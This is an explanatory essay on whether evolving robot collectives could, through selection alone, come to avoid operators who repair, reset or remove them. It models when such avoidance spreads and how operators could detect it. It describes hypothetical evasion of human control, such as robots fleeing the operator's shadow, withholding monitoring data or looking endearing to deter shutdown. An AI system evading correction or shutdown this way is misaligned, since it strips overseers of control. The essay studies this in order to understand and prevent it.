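# Can robot collectives evolve to avoid human intervention?

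## What would it mean for robots to avoid intervention without a self-model?

In evolutionary robotics, engineers produce control programs through copying, random change and selection instead of writing them by hand. Most of this work happens on a computer before anyone switches a robot on. In embodied evolution, however, some laboratories run the process on the robots themselves while they operate, and programs pass from robot to robot without a central computer choosing among them. People still recharge the robots, free them when they get stuck, reprogram them and retire them. These interventions may affect which programs spread, so a group of robots might become harder to reach over time even though no robot in it has any concept of itself, of the person or of being switched off.

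*Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) reports an experiment with eight robots, each about 12 centimetres across, on a walled floor about 2 metres long and 1.3 metres wide with a lamp in the middle. The more often a robot reached the lamp, the more often it broadcast pieces of its control program. A robot passing within about four centimetres could take in a piece and drive differently from then on. When a robot got stuck, a built-in routine turned it by a random amount until it came free. If a person instead watched for robots jammed against the wall or each other and lifted them out, that person would unintentionally influence which programs got time on the floor.

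The caretaker is realistic, even though the change is imaginary. Watson and colleagues conceded that research robots, including their own, need almost constant attention to keep running. *Pogobot* (Loi, Macabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot six centimetres wide that comes with a protective plastic hat for when people pick it up. Two Paris institutions use more than 200 of these robots every day, partly to study social learning and evolution.

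### Controllers, genomes and selection

A robot collective is a group of robots that act in a shared space. In *Signaling and Social Learning in Swarms of Robots* (2024), Cazenille, Toquebiau and colleagues define swarm robotics as a narrower field in which robots coordinate toward a common goal without a central controller, and each robot can sense and act only in its immediate surroundings. Recent work uses the idea of letting such robots learn from one another. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, a theoretical paper from 2026, bases its rules on robots that compare performance with their neighbours and tend to copy the better ones.

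The controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement. On the floor with the lamp it is about as small as a controller can be. Each robot has two light sensors, and the controller receives a single bit, *x*, which is 1 when the left sensor is the brighter and 0 otherwise. Two sums then set the motors:

left motor = *a*·*x* + *b*

right motor = *c*·*x* + *d*

The four numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are whole numbers from −8 to 7, which allows 65,536 different controllers. Apart from built-in routines, each controller gives the robot two things to do, one for each value of *x*. Larger controllers are usually neural networks with more sensors and numbers, but they work the same way.

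A controller's genome is the list of numbers that specifies it. A mutation is a small random change to the list when a robot passes it on. Here, a transmitted number is equally likely to stay the same, increase by one or decrease by one. Since the robots cannot build new robots, they reproduce by writing program code into existing machines, and a genome can spread to a machine only by replacing the genome already there. Selection is the process by which genomes that get copied more often become more common. Designers often steer selection with a score, such as the number of visits to the lamp, but it can occur without one. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, point out that genomes still differ in how well they spread without a score, because a robot's behaviour largely determines whether it meets another robot to send its genome to.

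*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes an older experiment in which populations of 80 controllers, initially set to random numbers, drove a round, two-wheeled robot through a maze. Each controller was scored on how efficiently it moved the robot. In fewer than 100 generations, most drove without collisions. The robot had six distance sensors on one side and two on the other. The score did not depend on the direction of travel, yet the best controllers in every population drove with the six-sensor side in front. Controllers that drove the other way had run into corners more often and left fewer descendants. The robots that drove with six sensors in front inherited the numbers that resulted from this history but had no access to the history itself.

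### What each intervention does to a robot and to its genome

The operator is the person who supervises the robots, and an intervention is any act by which the operator interrupts one of them. The type of intervention matters because what happens to a robot's body may not happen to its genome. Bredeche and colleagues therefore describe embodied evolution as two overlapping cycles. A robot senses and acts under its one active genome. Meanwhile, it receives genomes from other robots and stores them on board, and these eventually supply the next active genome.

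Handling means moving, repairing or recharging a robot. It does not change the robot's genome, but it changes where the robot is and how long it is out of circulation. Batteries make some handling unavoidable. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) reports running evolution for 1,000 evaluations in simulation but only 350 on real robots, a little under an hour at ten seconds each, because of limited battery life. While a robot is on a charger, it sends no copies of its genome to the robots on the floor. But a robot moved from a corner into the crowd will probably send out more copies than it would have from the corner, so handling can help a genome as well as hurt it.

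A reset replaces a robot's program or state, removing the active genome but leaving the body in place. For Pogobots, the operator uses a hand-held disc with ten infrared emitters, which can reprogram every robot in a cone reaching about 50 centimetres, or signal them to start or stop. A reset resembles the way robots routinely drop their active genome for a new one in embodied evolution, except that the operator picks the moment and the replacement. It doesn't affect copies in other robots. If the reset clears the active genome but not the robot's onboard store of genomes, close relatives of the deleted genome may soon control the same robot again.

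Removing a robot from the population also removes its active genome and anything else it has stored, but copies it sent out earlier remain. This would be different in the systems that *Embodied Artificial Evolution* (2012) describes, where reproduction makes new physical objects and selection destroys them. Each body in those systems has one genome for life, so removing the body also removes the genome.

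A robot's survival is therefore a poor guide to what will evolve on a floor with a fixed set of robots. Cazenille and colleagues borrow Richard Dawkins's image of the selfish gene and call the robots "merely vehicles" for the units that compete. A program that broadcasts to half the robots on the floor before getting its own robot removed can do better than one that keeps its robot safe in an empty corner.

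### Avoidance as a matter of history

Avoidance here means behaviour that makes intervention less likely and that is present because it had that effect in the past, either in earlier generations of an evolving population or in earlier trials of a robot that learns during its lifetime. This definition does not depend on what the robot knows or wants.

To say that robots without a self-model avoid intervention is to make a claim, which can be false, about which genomes spread and why. This follows the etiological, or backward-looking, account of function in the philosophy of biology. On that account, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, a trait's function lies only in effects that "have in the past contributed to the selection of organisms with that trait". The rival, forward-looking account defines function by the effects that a trait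 tends to have now and that help to keep it in the population. The backward-looking account is more useful for robots and operators because it explains why the behaviour exists at all. It also answers two old objections to talk of purpose that the encyclopedia lists: that such talk lets future outcomes explain present traits, and that it attributes the action of a mind where there is none.

Under this definition, nobody can recognise avoidance by watching a robot for a minute, because it depends on how the behaviour evolved. Suppose a robot rolls under a cupboard just as the operator reaches for it. If its controller was randomly generated, this is accidental evasion, and it stays accidental if it gives the genome no reproductive advantage. Every case of evolved avoidance must begin with such an accident. The behaviour becomes avoidance only if the tendency is heritable and later robots have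 it because it kept the operator from catching earlier ones.

Or suppose the robot turns away from the operator's hand. Many robots turn away from anything solid because someone programmed them to, and a hand and a wall may produce similar readings on a simple distance sensor. The routine for stuck robots on the floor with the lamp was designed in this way. It ran independently of the evolving controller, and selection did not shape it. Even where wall avoidance has evolved, as it did in the maze, a robot that turns away from a hand is showing a reaction that spread because of walls. Such a robot may well be harder to catch, but showing that it avoids intervention would still require a comparison, for instance with a population that evolved in the same room without anyone picking robots up.

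### Why selection needs no self-model

A self-model is a robot's internal representation of itself, which it could use to predict what will happen to it. A planning robot with a good self-model might resist shutdown by reasoning. It could predict that the person walking over will switch it off, infer that it cannot finish its task while off, and choose a route that keeps a table between itself and the person. Each step requires the robot to represent something, such as the person, the switch, or its own future.

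Selection produces a similar result without a self-model. Some robots happen to speed up under a shadow, and the operator catches fewer of these than of the others. If being caught means a robot's genome is copied less, the next generation contains more robots that speed up under shadows. These robots need only the reaction, because the consequences of being caught fell on earlier robots.

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how few neurons avoidance can require. The adult hermaphrodite has 302. When touched lightly on the front half of its body, the worm quickly reverses, and *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, a review of the worm's sense of touch, traces this response to three touch-sensing neurons. The worm also stops its exploratory head movements while it backs away. This response helps it escape threats such as a fungus that catches worms in tightening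 rings. *The C. elegans touch response facilitates escape from predacious fungi*, a 2011 experimental study, found a delay between a worm entering a ring and the ring closing, long enough for the worm to withdraw. Mutants that fail to stop their head movements were caught more efficiently than normal worms.

The worm can escape this way without representing fungi, death or itself. It reacts to touch, which has often enough led to harm. *Turning away from danger* (Liu and Scholz, 2020) classes such escapes among stereotyped responses, which animals do not have to learn, and mentions a piece of amber about 100 million years old that seems to preserve a small worm trying to get away from a carnivorous fungus. The experiment with mutants shows that the full response helps worms escape now, but it only suggests that fungi shaped the behaviour. A claim that robots have evolved to avoid their operator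 would likewise need evidence that the operator's interventions shaped the behaviour, as well as evidence that avoidance helps the robots now.

Not every internal representation is a self-model. In another experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, robots with a simulated battery evolved to explore an arena and return to a charging patch with about a tenth of their charge left. Their networks represented the robot's location, much as certain cells in a rat's brain do, and combined this with the battery reading. The robots had something like a map of a room and a gauge, though an observer might say they feared running flat. Floreano and Keller describe this as a representation of the environment.

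Evolved avoidance and reasoned resistance may look alike, but they differ in ways that an operator could use. A planner can resist the first shutdown anyone attempts, whereas a population evolves avoidance only after interventions have affected some genomes more than others. A planner can also account for a new off-switch as soon as it learns of one, while an evolved reaction is tied to whatever cue used to accompany intervention. If robots have evolved to speed up under shadows, an operator who casts no shadow could approach them without triggering that reaction, at least until selection produced a new one. An evolved controller also contains no goal of staying switched on that an engineer could delete. In the smallest case, it is just four numbers that set motor speeds. The engineer could instead change the conditions under which genomes get copied.

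### Why it would still count against corrigibility

A machine is corrigible if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. It does not have to welcome or understand these interventions, but it must not make them harder. The term is mostly used in discussions of machines that reason about their goals, and how far it applies to a whole population is a separate question.

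Evolved avoidance would make robots less corrigible even without a self-model, because they would be equally hard to correct whatever caused the avoidance. If the robots most in need of a new program are also the hardest to catch, their faults stay in the population and may spread. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) discuss the ethics of evolving machines in *Robot Evolution*. They argue that robots that change from one generation to the next could adapt to escape human control measures, and that animal-level intelligence might be enough for them to do significant harm. This is an argument about a future technology, and they report no case of it. Some of their examples show how robots might avoid control without running away. They might stop sharing the data people use to monitor them, or evolve big eyes and pleasant sounds that make a person reluctant to switch them off.

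Some avoidance is harmless by this standard. If the operator lifts out only jammed robots, and the population evolves to jam less as a result, the operator intervenes less because there is less need to, which is what the operator wanted. Avoidance is worrying when the need remains but the operator has less opportunity to intervene, for example when robots still jam but now do so under the cupboard.

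Building in obedience at the start doesn't settle the matter either. Eiben and colleagues warn that values installed in the first robots may not persist in their descendants, and recommend checking each new robot for them. An engineer could instead keep a stop routine outside the genome, where mutation wouldn't change it, as Watson and colleagues did with their routine for stuck robots. But the evolving controller would still determine where the robot drives, and so whether it is in range when the operator sends the stop signal.

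## When does selection favour robots that avoid the operator?

Selection favours avoidance only if the robots differ in how they behave near the operator and pass those differences on with their genomes. Something they can sense, such as a shadow, must also tend to come before an intervention. The intervention must reduce the number of copies that a robot's genome leaves, and avoidance must save more copies than it loses.

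Selection can favour avoidance only if robots differ in how they react to the operator. *Testing biological hypotheses with embodied robots* reports an experiment with a population of six swimming robots modelled on an extinct jawless fish. Each robot approached a lamp, which stood for food, and fled from another robot that chased it. The experimenters programmed the escape manoeuvre, but the distance at which a robot noticed something and fled could evolve between 10 and 60 centimetres. By the fifth generation all six had almost the same detection distance, so selection could hardly act on it and the average barely moved. Similarly, if every robot in a collective reacts identically to a hand, the robots left behind will react just as the removed ones did, whichever ones the operator removes.

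### A model with two kinds of robot

A simple model shows how many copying opportunities an avoider can lose before selection stops favouring avoidance. Suppose a collective contains ordinary robots and avoiders, which differ only in that avoiders speed up under a shadow. In each generation, every genome gets one run in a robot and a chance to copy itself. An ordinary robot has probability *r* of being removed by the operator before its genome is copied. An avoider has probability *r*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of removals that speeding up prevents. An avoider also loses a fraction *c* of its copying opportunities, because speeding up under every shadow leaves it less time near other robots. A reset counts as a removal if it wipes the genome before the genome has spread.

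Fitness is the average number of copies a genome leaves, on a scale where an ordinary robot that nobody disturbs scores 1:

ordinary fitness = 1 − *r*

avoider fitness = (1 − *c*)(1 − *r* + *re*)

Avoiders spread when (1 − *c*)(1 − *r* + *re*) > 1 − *r*. Multiplying out the left side and cancelling 1 − *r* leaves *re* > *c*(1 − *r* + *re*), which gives the highest cost that avoidance can bear:

*c* < *re* / (1 − *r* + *re*)

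The top of the fraction is the share of avoiders that escape removal because of the reaction, and the bottom is the share that escape in total. If an operator removes a fifth of the ordinary robots (*r* = 0.2) and the reaction prevents half of the removals (*e* = 0.5), selection favours avoidance as long as it reduces copying opportunities by less than about 11%. If the operator removes only one robot in a hundred, the limit drops to about 0.5%, so an operator who rarely removes robots selects only for avoidance that barely reduces copying. The same condition would apply to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's claim in *Evolvable AI* that imperfect control of reproduction selects for traits that escape it.

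Suppose the reaction costs 2% (*c* = 0.02). Ordinary robots have a fitness of 0.8 and avoiders 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882, a ratio of 1.1025. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, explains that with separate generations this ratio determines how the mix of types changes, provided that neither crowding nor the mix itself alters it. The number of avoiders per ordinary robot grows by the factor 1.1025 every generation. To get from 1% to 50%, avoiders must go from 1 per 99 ordinary robots to 1 per 1, so the number of generations is

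ln 99 / ln 1.1025 = 4.595 / 0.0976 ≈ 47.

An operator would notice very little for a long time. Avoiders make up 2.6% of the population after ten generations and are still under 10% after 24. They reach 99% after about 94 generations. If a generation lasted 15 minutes, avoidance would go from rare to common in about twelve hours.

Biologists also use this calculation in reverse. *Mixed Wolbachia infections resolve rapidly during in vitro evolution* tracked two strains of a bacterium that lives inside fruit fly cells and calculated their relative fitness from the slope of the logarithm of their ratio over time. An operator could estimate the relative fitness of robots that avoid the shadow in the same way, by passing a test shadow over the robots in each generation and counting how many speed up.

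How much a robot loses by avoiding people depends on the room as well as on the robot. On the floor with the lamp, where robots could copy only at very close range, a robot hiding under a cupboard would copy almost nothing. A stronger transmitter would let it copy from there. False alarms add to the loss. If fifty people walk past for every one who picks up a robot, an avoider reacts fifty-one times and benefits at most once. A task can also put avoiders at a disadvantage. Haasdijk (2015), in *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, studied the trade-off evolution must make when a robot's task reduces its chance of survival. An operator could create a similar trade-off by putting the lamp on the desk where people pick robots up, so that robots that keep away from people also miss the lamp.

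### Chance in a population of twenty

The figure of 47 generations assumes a population large enough for luck to average out. Robot collectives are rarely that large. Bredeche and colleagues describe early embodied evolution as a search method for fewer than 10 robots. The experiments they count since 2010 with 100 or more robots were done in simulation. In a population of 20, a new kind of avoider starts as a single mutant. The operator may catch it anyway, or it may happen to meet no other robot before its run ends.

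The Moran process is a standard model of luck in a population of fixed size. At each step one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces an individual picked at random. Eventually the mutant's descendants either fill the population or die out. As *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) sets out, the two fitnesses affect the outcome only through their ratio. McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin (2013), in *Formal properties of the probability of fixation*, give the exact probability that a single mutant takes over. Written in terms of the fitness ratio *F* and the number of robots *N*, it is

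(1 − 1/*F*) / (1 − 1/*F*ᴺ).

For *F* = 1.1025 and *N* = 20, this comes to 0.093 / 0.858, or about 0.11. A neutral mutant, which has no advantage or disadvantage, takes over with probability 1/20, or 0.05. The avoider is about twice as likely to take over as a neutral mutant, but it still dies out about nine times out of ten. Mutation would keep supplying new avoiders, though. If each one arose only after the last had died out, the chance that at least one took over would pass one half with the seventh avoider.

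Selection is much easier to tell from luck in a larger population, although the odds for a single avoider hardly change. Among 200 robots, the avoider takes over with probability 0.093 and a neutral mutant with probability 0.005. With eight robots, as on the floor with the lamp, the probabilities are 0.17 and 0.125, and a researcher would need many repeated runs to tell them apart. Luck can also spread a harmful trait. A mutant less fit than the rest by the same factor of 1.1025 still takes over a population of 20 about 1.7% of the time.

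Biologists call this random change genetic drift. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report, summarises a talk in which the biologist Mike Lynch explained that a gene needs a larger advantage in a small population for selection to spread it. This helps explain why mammals carry more useless DNA than bacteria, whose populations are far larger. In mammals, a little extra DNA does too little harm for selection to remove it.

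The fish robot experiment shows that drift can be mistaken for selection. The researchers also ran their breeding program three times on a computer, with mutation and mating but no selection. In some cases a trait still moved steadily in one direction over several generations, and chance alone could produce changes as large as those in the physical robots. A steady rise in avoidance in one small collective would therefore be weak evidence that the operator had caused it.

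Common ancestry is also weak evidence that selection favours avoiding the operator. Boumaza (2017), in *Phylogeny of Embodied Evolutionary Robotics*, recorded the family trees of 200 simulated robots over 100 generations, in 30 runs for each of several strengths of selection. Even when robots picked at random among the genomes they had received, most founders' lines died out quickly, and every genome at the end descended from a single founder. So even if all the robots on a floor descend from one that once avoided the operator, avoiding the operator may not have helped its line survive.

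### When avoidance stops paying

In the model so far, a robot that the operator catches leaves no copies. Real interventions vary more than this, and one more number covers much of the variation. Let *g* be the copying that a robot achieves if the operator reaches it, as a share of what it would have achieved undisturbed. Ordinary fitness becomes 1 − *r*(1 − *g*), and avoider fitness becomes (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*(1 − *e*)(1 − *g*)). With the same values of *r*, *e* and *c* as before, the results are:

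| What happens when the operator reaches a robot | *g* | Ordinary fitness | Avoider fitness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal before any copying | 0 | 0.800 | 0.882 | 1.103 |
| Removal halfway through copying | 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.931 | 1.034 |
| Removal after four-fifths of copying | 0.8 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Removal after all copying | 1 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Rescue that adds half as much copying again | 1.5 | 1.100 | 1.029 | 0.935 |

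Selection for avoidance is weaker when the operator removes robots later. If the operator reaches robots halfway through their copying, avoiders need about 136 generations to go from 1% to 50% of the population, instead of 47. Once robots have finished about 80% of their copying before the operator reaches them, the disadvantages of avoidance outweigh its benefits, and selection begins to remove it.

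The same reasoning is central to the evolutionary theory of ageing. Giaimo (2021), in *Medawar and Hamilton on the selective forces in the evolution of ageing*, explains William Hamilton's result that a change in mortality at a given age affects fitness in proportion to the reproduction still to come. J. B. S. Haldane had already remarked that selection does not act against genes whose effects come after the reproductive period. By this reasoning, robots would gain no advantage from avoiding an operator who collected them only after they had finished broadcasting. But by then, any faulty program would have had the whole broadcasting period to spread.

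Rescue reverses the direction of selection, favouring robots that approach the operator over robots that flee. Repairing or recharging a robot lets its genome go on copying when it would otherwise have stopped. Suppose a rescue adds half as much copying again, as in the table, and a mutant heads towards shadows, which makes the operator 50% more likely to reach it but reduces its copying opportunities by 2%. Its fitness is 1.127, against 1.1 for an ordinary robot. A real rescue could be worth considerably more, because a robot with a flat battery copies nothing until someone recharges it. Replacing a broken body with a new one that carries the same genome would also help the genome, and Bredeche and colleagues expect that robots whose bodies people could replace or recycle would evolve riskier behaviour.

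Most operators both rescue and remove robots. If robots sense the same shadow before a rescue and before a removal, selection depends on the average value of *g*. With the table's values for rescue and early removal, selection favours avoidance until slightly more than half of the interventions are rescues. If the cues differ, selection can act on the response to each cue separately. An operator who always carries a charging cable to a rescue and a box to a removal might end up with robots that approach the cable and flee from the box.

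Stopping every robot at once does not favour avoiders within the population, because it reduces copying by avoiders and ordinary robots by the same factor and leaves their relative rates of copying unchanged. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* reports a parallel result for animals, where adding the same risk of death at every age lowers the population's growth rate by that amount but does not change the strength of selection on each trait. This holds only if the shutdown reaches every robot. The hand-held Pogobot controller has a short range, so robots beyond it would keep running and copying, and any heritable tendency to stay out of range would spread. Selection could also act between populations if a laboratory kept several and restarted only the ones that were easy to stop.

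Selection cannot favour using a cue to evade removal if the cue does not predict removal. Suppose the operator picks robots at random and deactivates them by radio, without casting a shadow. Robots that speed up under shadows are then as likely to be removed as any others, so *e* is zero, the ratio falls to 1 − *c*, or 0.98, and selection works against the reaction. A genome can still gain by copying earlier, so that it loses less when its robot is deactivated. Earlier copying would make random removal less effective at stopping faulty programs, but it isn't avoidance, because it does not make removal any less likely.

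### The same calculation as a covariance

The two-type model is a special case of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 and which applies to any trait that can be measured in ancestors and descendants. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in the form

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

Here *z* is the value of the trait, *w* is fitness, and a bar marks the population average. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection, and measures how strongly robots with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The remaining term averages the changes in the trait between a robot and its copies, such as those caused by mutation.

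For avoidance, *z* is 1 for an avoider and 0 for an ordinary robot, so the average of *z* is the share of avoiders, *p*. *The Price equation program* (2018) uses the same coding for populations of two types. The covariance is then *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in fitness of 0.082. In one generation, selection raises the share of avoiders by 0.1 percentage points when they make up 1% of the population and by 2.4 points when they make up 50%. For the same difference in fitness, selection works fastest when the population is evenly mixed and stops when every robot is of one type.

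The two-type model assumes perfect copying, so it sets the remaining term to zero. This is a large assumption for robots, because mutation altered most of the numbers that robots transmitted on the floor with the lamp. If mutations destroyed the reaction in more than about 9% of the avoiders' copies and rarely recreated it, avoiders would decline despite their advantage over ordinary robots.

Some biologists object that the Price equation is true by definition and therefore explains nothing. Frank agrees that it is a mathematical identity, but defends it as a way to separate selection from other causes of change. The critics have a point about forecasting, since the equation describes a single step from ancestors to descendants. The figure of 47 generations also depends on *r*, *e* and *c* staying the same.

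Many forms of avoidance would vary by degree, such as the distance at which a robot turns away from a hand. The breeder's equation is more convenient for these. It predicts how much a trait's average will change in one generation by multiplying the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's average by the heritability, which is the fraction of that difference that offspring inherit. If robots turn away at 20 centimetres on average, those that reproduce turn away at 22, and the heritability is one half, the next generation should turn away at about 21. In the fish experiment, the researchers measured the difference between parents and population for each trait in every generation, compared the predicted change with the actual change, and attributed the discrepancy to chance.

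### What the model leaves out

Neighbouring robots are often relatives, because genomes pass between robots that meet. If an operator who misses one robot picks up the next, and that robot carries the same genome, the escape doesn't help the genome spread, and the reaction still hinders it. *Inclusive fitness forces of selection in an age-structured population* models a similar effect in animals whose offspring compete with those of their relatives. Selection for producing more offspring at a given age is then generally weaker than in Hamilton's calculation. Relatedness could also favour behaviour that the two-type model rules out, such as a robot drawing the operator away from a crowd of its own copies and being removed as a result.

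The strength of selection for avoidance depends on how the operator responds to it. Suppose an operator has to remove a fifth of all the robots in each generation and keeps trying until that many have been removed. As avoiders spread, the operator has to make more attempts, and ordinary robots become more likely to be removed. When nearly every robot is an avoider, the remaining ordinary robots face a removal probability of 0.4, and the fitness ratio has risen from 1.10 to 1.31. The operator's persistence would therefore speed up the evolution of avoidance. An operator who gave up on robots that were hard to catch would instead weaken selection for avoidance, because all the robots would face fewer removals.

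The model also tracks the share of each type and assumes that the collective stays the same size. *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution* (2026) shows how hard a constant size can be to achieve, comparing several rules for removing simulated robots that must move around to find mates. Populations tended to die out or grow out of control when removal depended on chance. Removing the robots with the lowest scores kept numbers steady, but then a robot's position no longer affected its survival. If an operator removed robots this way, selection would not favour those that kept their distance.

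Finally, real robots evolve several traits at once. Speed might spread because fast robots reach the lamp more often, and fast robots are also harder to catch. Even a small amount of selection for a task soon produced good obstacle avoidance and foraging in *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (Fernández Pérez, Boumaza and Charpillet, 2014). The fish experiment measured side effects of selection. The average number of vertebrae in the robots' tails rose from 4.7 to 5.7, but in one of the generations when it rose, direct selection on vertebrae was close to zero. That generation's increase came from chance and from selection on detection distance, which happened to be correlated with the number of vertebrae at the time. In the same way, an operator might find robots harder to catch every week even if no intervention had ever affected which genomes spread.

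## How does evolution run on real robots, and what does the operator do there?

Watson and colleagues wanted the first experiment in embodied evolution to leave the operator with nothing to do. They took this goal from a manuscript that Phil Husbands and two co-authors presented in 1992, in which robots evolve while they work and nobody has to evaluate them, breed them or reposition them for another trial. People still appear in the accounts of later experiments, and whether the robots could have evolved to avoid intervention depends on exactly what those people did.

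### Eight robots on a powered floor

Watson and colleagues found a substitute for each of these jobs. They replaced the evaluator with a number that each of the eight robots kept, called its energy, which was unrelated to its battery. The number rose by 127 whenever the robot reached the lamp and fell by 1 whenever it broadcast, within limits of 10 and 255.

The robots passed on genes by a rule, without a breeder. On each pass through its program, a robot broadcast one randomly chosen number from the four in its genome, with a probability of roughly its energy divided by 255. A robot within range could then replace its own version of that number with the one it received, and was less likely to do so the more energy it had. A robot that had gone a long time without reaching the lamp therefore broadcast on about 4% of passes and accepted about 96% of the numbers it received. A single visit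 to the lamp changed these figures to about 54% and 46%. A robot kept its energy when it accepted new numbers, so a poor controller could spread for a while using the energy from its predecessor's visits.

Repositioning and recharging were automatic too. An infrared beacon above the lamp triggered a built-in routine that drove the robot to a random place at the edge of the pen. The floor was made of steel strips wired alternately to the two poles of a power supply, and each robot drew current through four contacts on its underside. Claude Shannon had described the same arrangement in a 1950 internal memo at Bell Labs.

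Each run lasted 140 minutes. All the controllers started with four zeros, which produce no movement, yet within 20 minutes the population was reaching the lamp about four times a minute. It eventually overtook a controller that Watson and colleagues had tuned by hand. Based on six runs of each, they estimated a 0.935 probability that evolution outperformed the hand design. Many populations settled on a looping path, always turning the same way but changing the radius of the curve, and robots sometimes approached the lamp in reverse.

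People still placed the robots in a tight cluster at the start, because robots out of range of each other cannot exchange genes. This placement could not have favoured any genome, since all of them were identical at that point. Watson and colleagues also thank two people for maintaining the robots. A repair during a run could have affected which genes spread, either by returning a robot to the floor with its genome intact or by keeping it off the floor.

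Even so, the robots would have had little capacity to evolve avoidance. A person's shadow might flip the controller's single input bit, but the robot would then respond as if the lamp were on its other side. No mutation could change its reaction to shadows without also changing how it steered towards the lamp. The robots' hardware also provided no way to monitor the exchange of genes, so Watson and colleagues could not have checked whether handling the robots affected it.

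The repositioning routine resembles an intervention because it interrupts a robot and moves it somewhere else. If it had only taken robots away from potential mates, selection might have favoured robots that stayed clear of the lamp. But each interruption came with 127 units of energy, and the robots that were interrupted most also spread their genes most. An operator could likewise give a robot extra broadcasts each time someone handles it.

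### Evolution without a score

Ten years later, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, did away with the score. Their algorithm, mEDEA, runs separately on every robot and repeats the same cycle in each generation:

1. The robot drives under its active genome for a fixed time and continuously broadcasts that genome to any robot within range.
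2. Meanwhile, it stores the genomes it receives from other robots in a list.
3. When the time is up, it deletes its own active genome.
4. It picks one genome from the list at random, regardless of how well the robot that sent it was doing.
5. It mutates the chosen genome slightly, makes it the new active genome and empties the list.

A robot with an empty list stops and stays inactive until a passing robot supplies a genome.

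Selection still occurs even though each robot picks its next genome at random. The third step deletes every genome after one generation, so a genome can last only through copies in other robots' lists. If a list holds *n* genomes, each has a 1/*n* chance of becoming that robot's next controller. A genome in six lists of four genomes each will leave 1.5 successors on average, while one in two such lists will leave 0.5. Genomes that make their robots meet many others therefore become more common. So do genomes that keep their robots running, because a robot that has stopped no longer broadcasts. Bredeche and colleagues point out that these two requirements can conflict, for example when the best places to find energy are far from other robots.

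Selection disappears if every robot receives every other robot's genome, because all the genomes are then equally likely to be picked.

### From plenty to scarcity

Bredeche and colleagues first tested mEDEA in simulation, with 100 robots in an arena with obstacles. They ran the experiment 100 times for 150 generations. During the first 75 generations, robots did not need energy and only had to meet one another. Energy then became necessary, without any signal to the robots. A robot could store 400 units and used one per time step, so a full store lasted one generation of 400 steps. Each food item supplied 100 units. Food grew back more slowly when more robots were active, taking up to ten generations. Even 80 perfectly coordinated robots could not all have stayed active.

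The number of active robots dropped after the change but soon recovered as the genomes of a few survivors spread. The population died out in three of the 100 runs. In the easy period, the robots had evolved to avoid obstacles but explored little. Under scarcity, they travelled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck in areas without food, and in some conditions they drove towards food they detected.

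When a robot ran out of energy, it stopped and lost its genome. At the end of the generation, the simulation automatically gave it enough energy for slightly more than one further generation, and it waited for another robot to bring it a genome. With physical robots, an operator would do this recharging. It could not select for avoiding the operator or for seeking help, because the robot's genome was already gone when the energy arrived. If an operator recharged robots before they lost their genomes, robots that tended to run out of energy where the operator could easily reach them would have an advantage.

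Bredeche and colleagues used the number of active robots as a measure of performance partly because they wanted to minimise external intervention, for example by a human in a robotic set-up. In the simulation, every stalled robot received energy, so fewer interventions could only mean that fewer robots had stalled. With a human operator, the number of interventions could also fall because the robots had become harder to reach. An engineer trying to reduce interventions would therefore need to count the robots that needed help as well as those that got it.

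Without a score, Bredeche and colleagues also had to check that evolution had improved the genomes. They took one genome from each of ten generations, copied each into ten robots, switched off mutation and let the genomes compete for 100 generations. Across more than 1,000 contests, genomes from later generations tended to end up in more robots. A similar contest could test for avoidance. Genomes from a population with a history of removals would compete with genomes from an undisturbed population, once with an operator removing robots and once without. If the earlier removals had selected for avoidance, the first group should do better mainly when the operator was removing robots.

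### A marker that did nothing

Another simulation shows how easily someone could mistake other behaviour for avoidance. Bredeche and colleagues put a marker, which they called a sun, at one end of an empty arena and moved it to the opposite end every 50 generations. Each robot could sense the marker's direction and distance. The marker supplied no energy and did no harm. They tried populations of 10 to 80 robots with three radio ranges, for a total of 5,112 runs, then picked one run at random from each of the 213 combinations and classified it by hand:

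| What the population did | Share of sampled runs |
|---|---|
| Gathered towards the marker | 59% |
| Gathered away from the marker | 8% |
| Split between two strategies | 3% |
| Something else, such as following walls | 10% |
| Died out | 20% |

With 50 or more robots, 85% of runs ended with the whole population going towards the marker. Bredeche and colleagues suggest that this happens because robots need to meet to spread their genomes, and they meet if they all head for the same landmark. They could presumably also meet on the side opposite the marker, since robots that sense the marker can find that side too.

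If a person sat quietly at one end of the room in place of the marker, the robots in some populations would gather at the far wall generation after generation. A visitor might conclude that they had evolved to avoid people, even though nobody had ever touched a robot. In many more populations, the robots would gather around the person and seem tame, for reasons equally unrelated to human intervention.

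The experiment also suggests that an operator's position could affect how much of a disadvantage avoidance is. If the operator removes robots at the place where they meet, the first robots to stay away will find few others to exchange genomes with. This disadvantage is much smaller once many robots gather elsewhere. A population might therefore keep using its meeting place despite a good deal of removal there, then abandon it suddenly. The two-type model of selection can't reproduce this effect because it keeps the disadvantage of avoidance fixed.

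### Twenty e-pucks and a person with a marker

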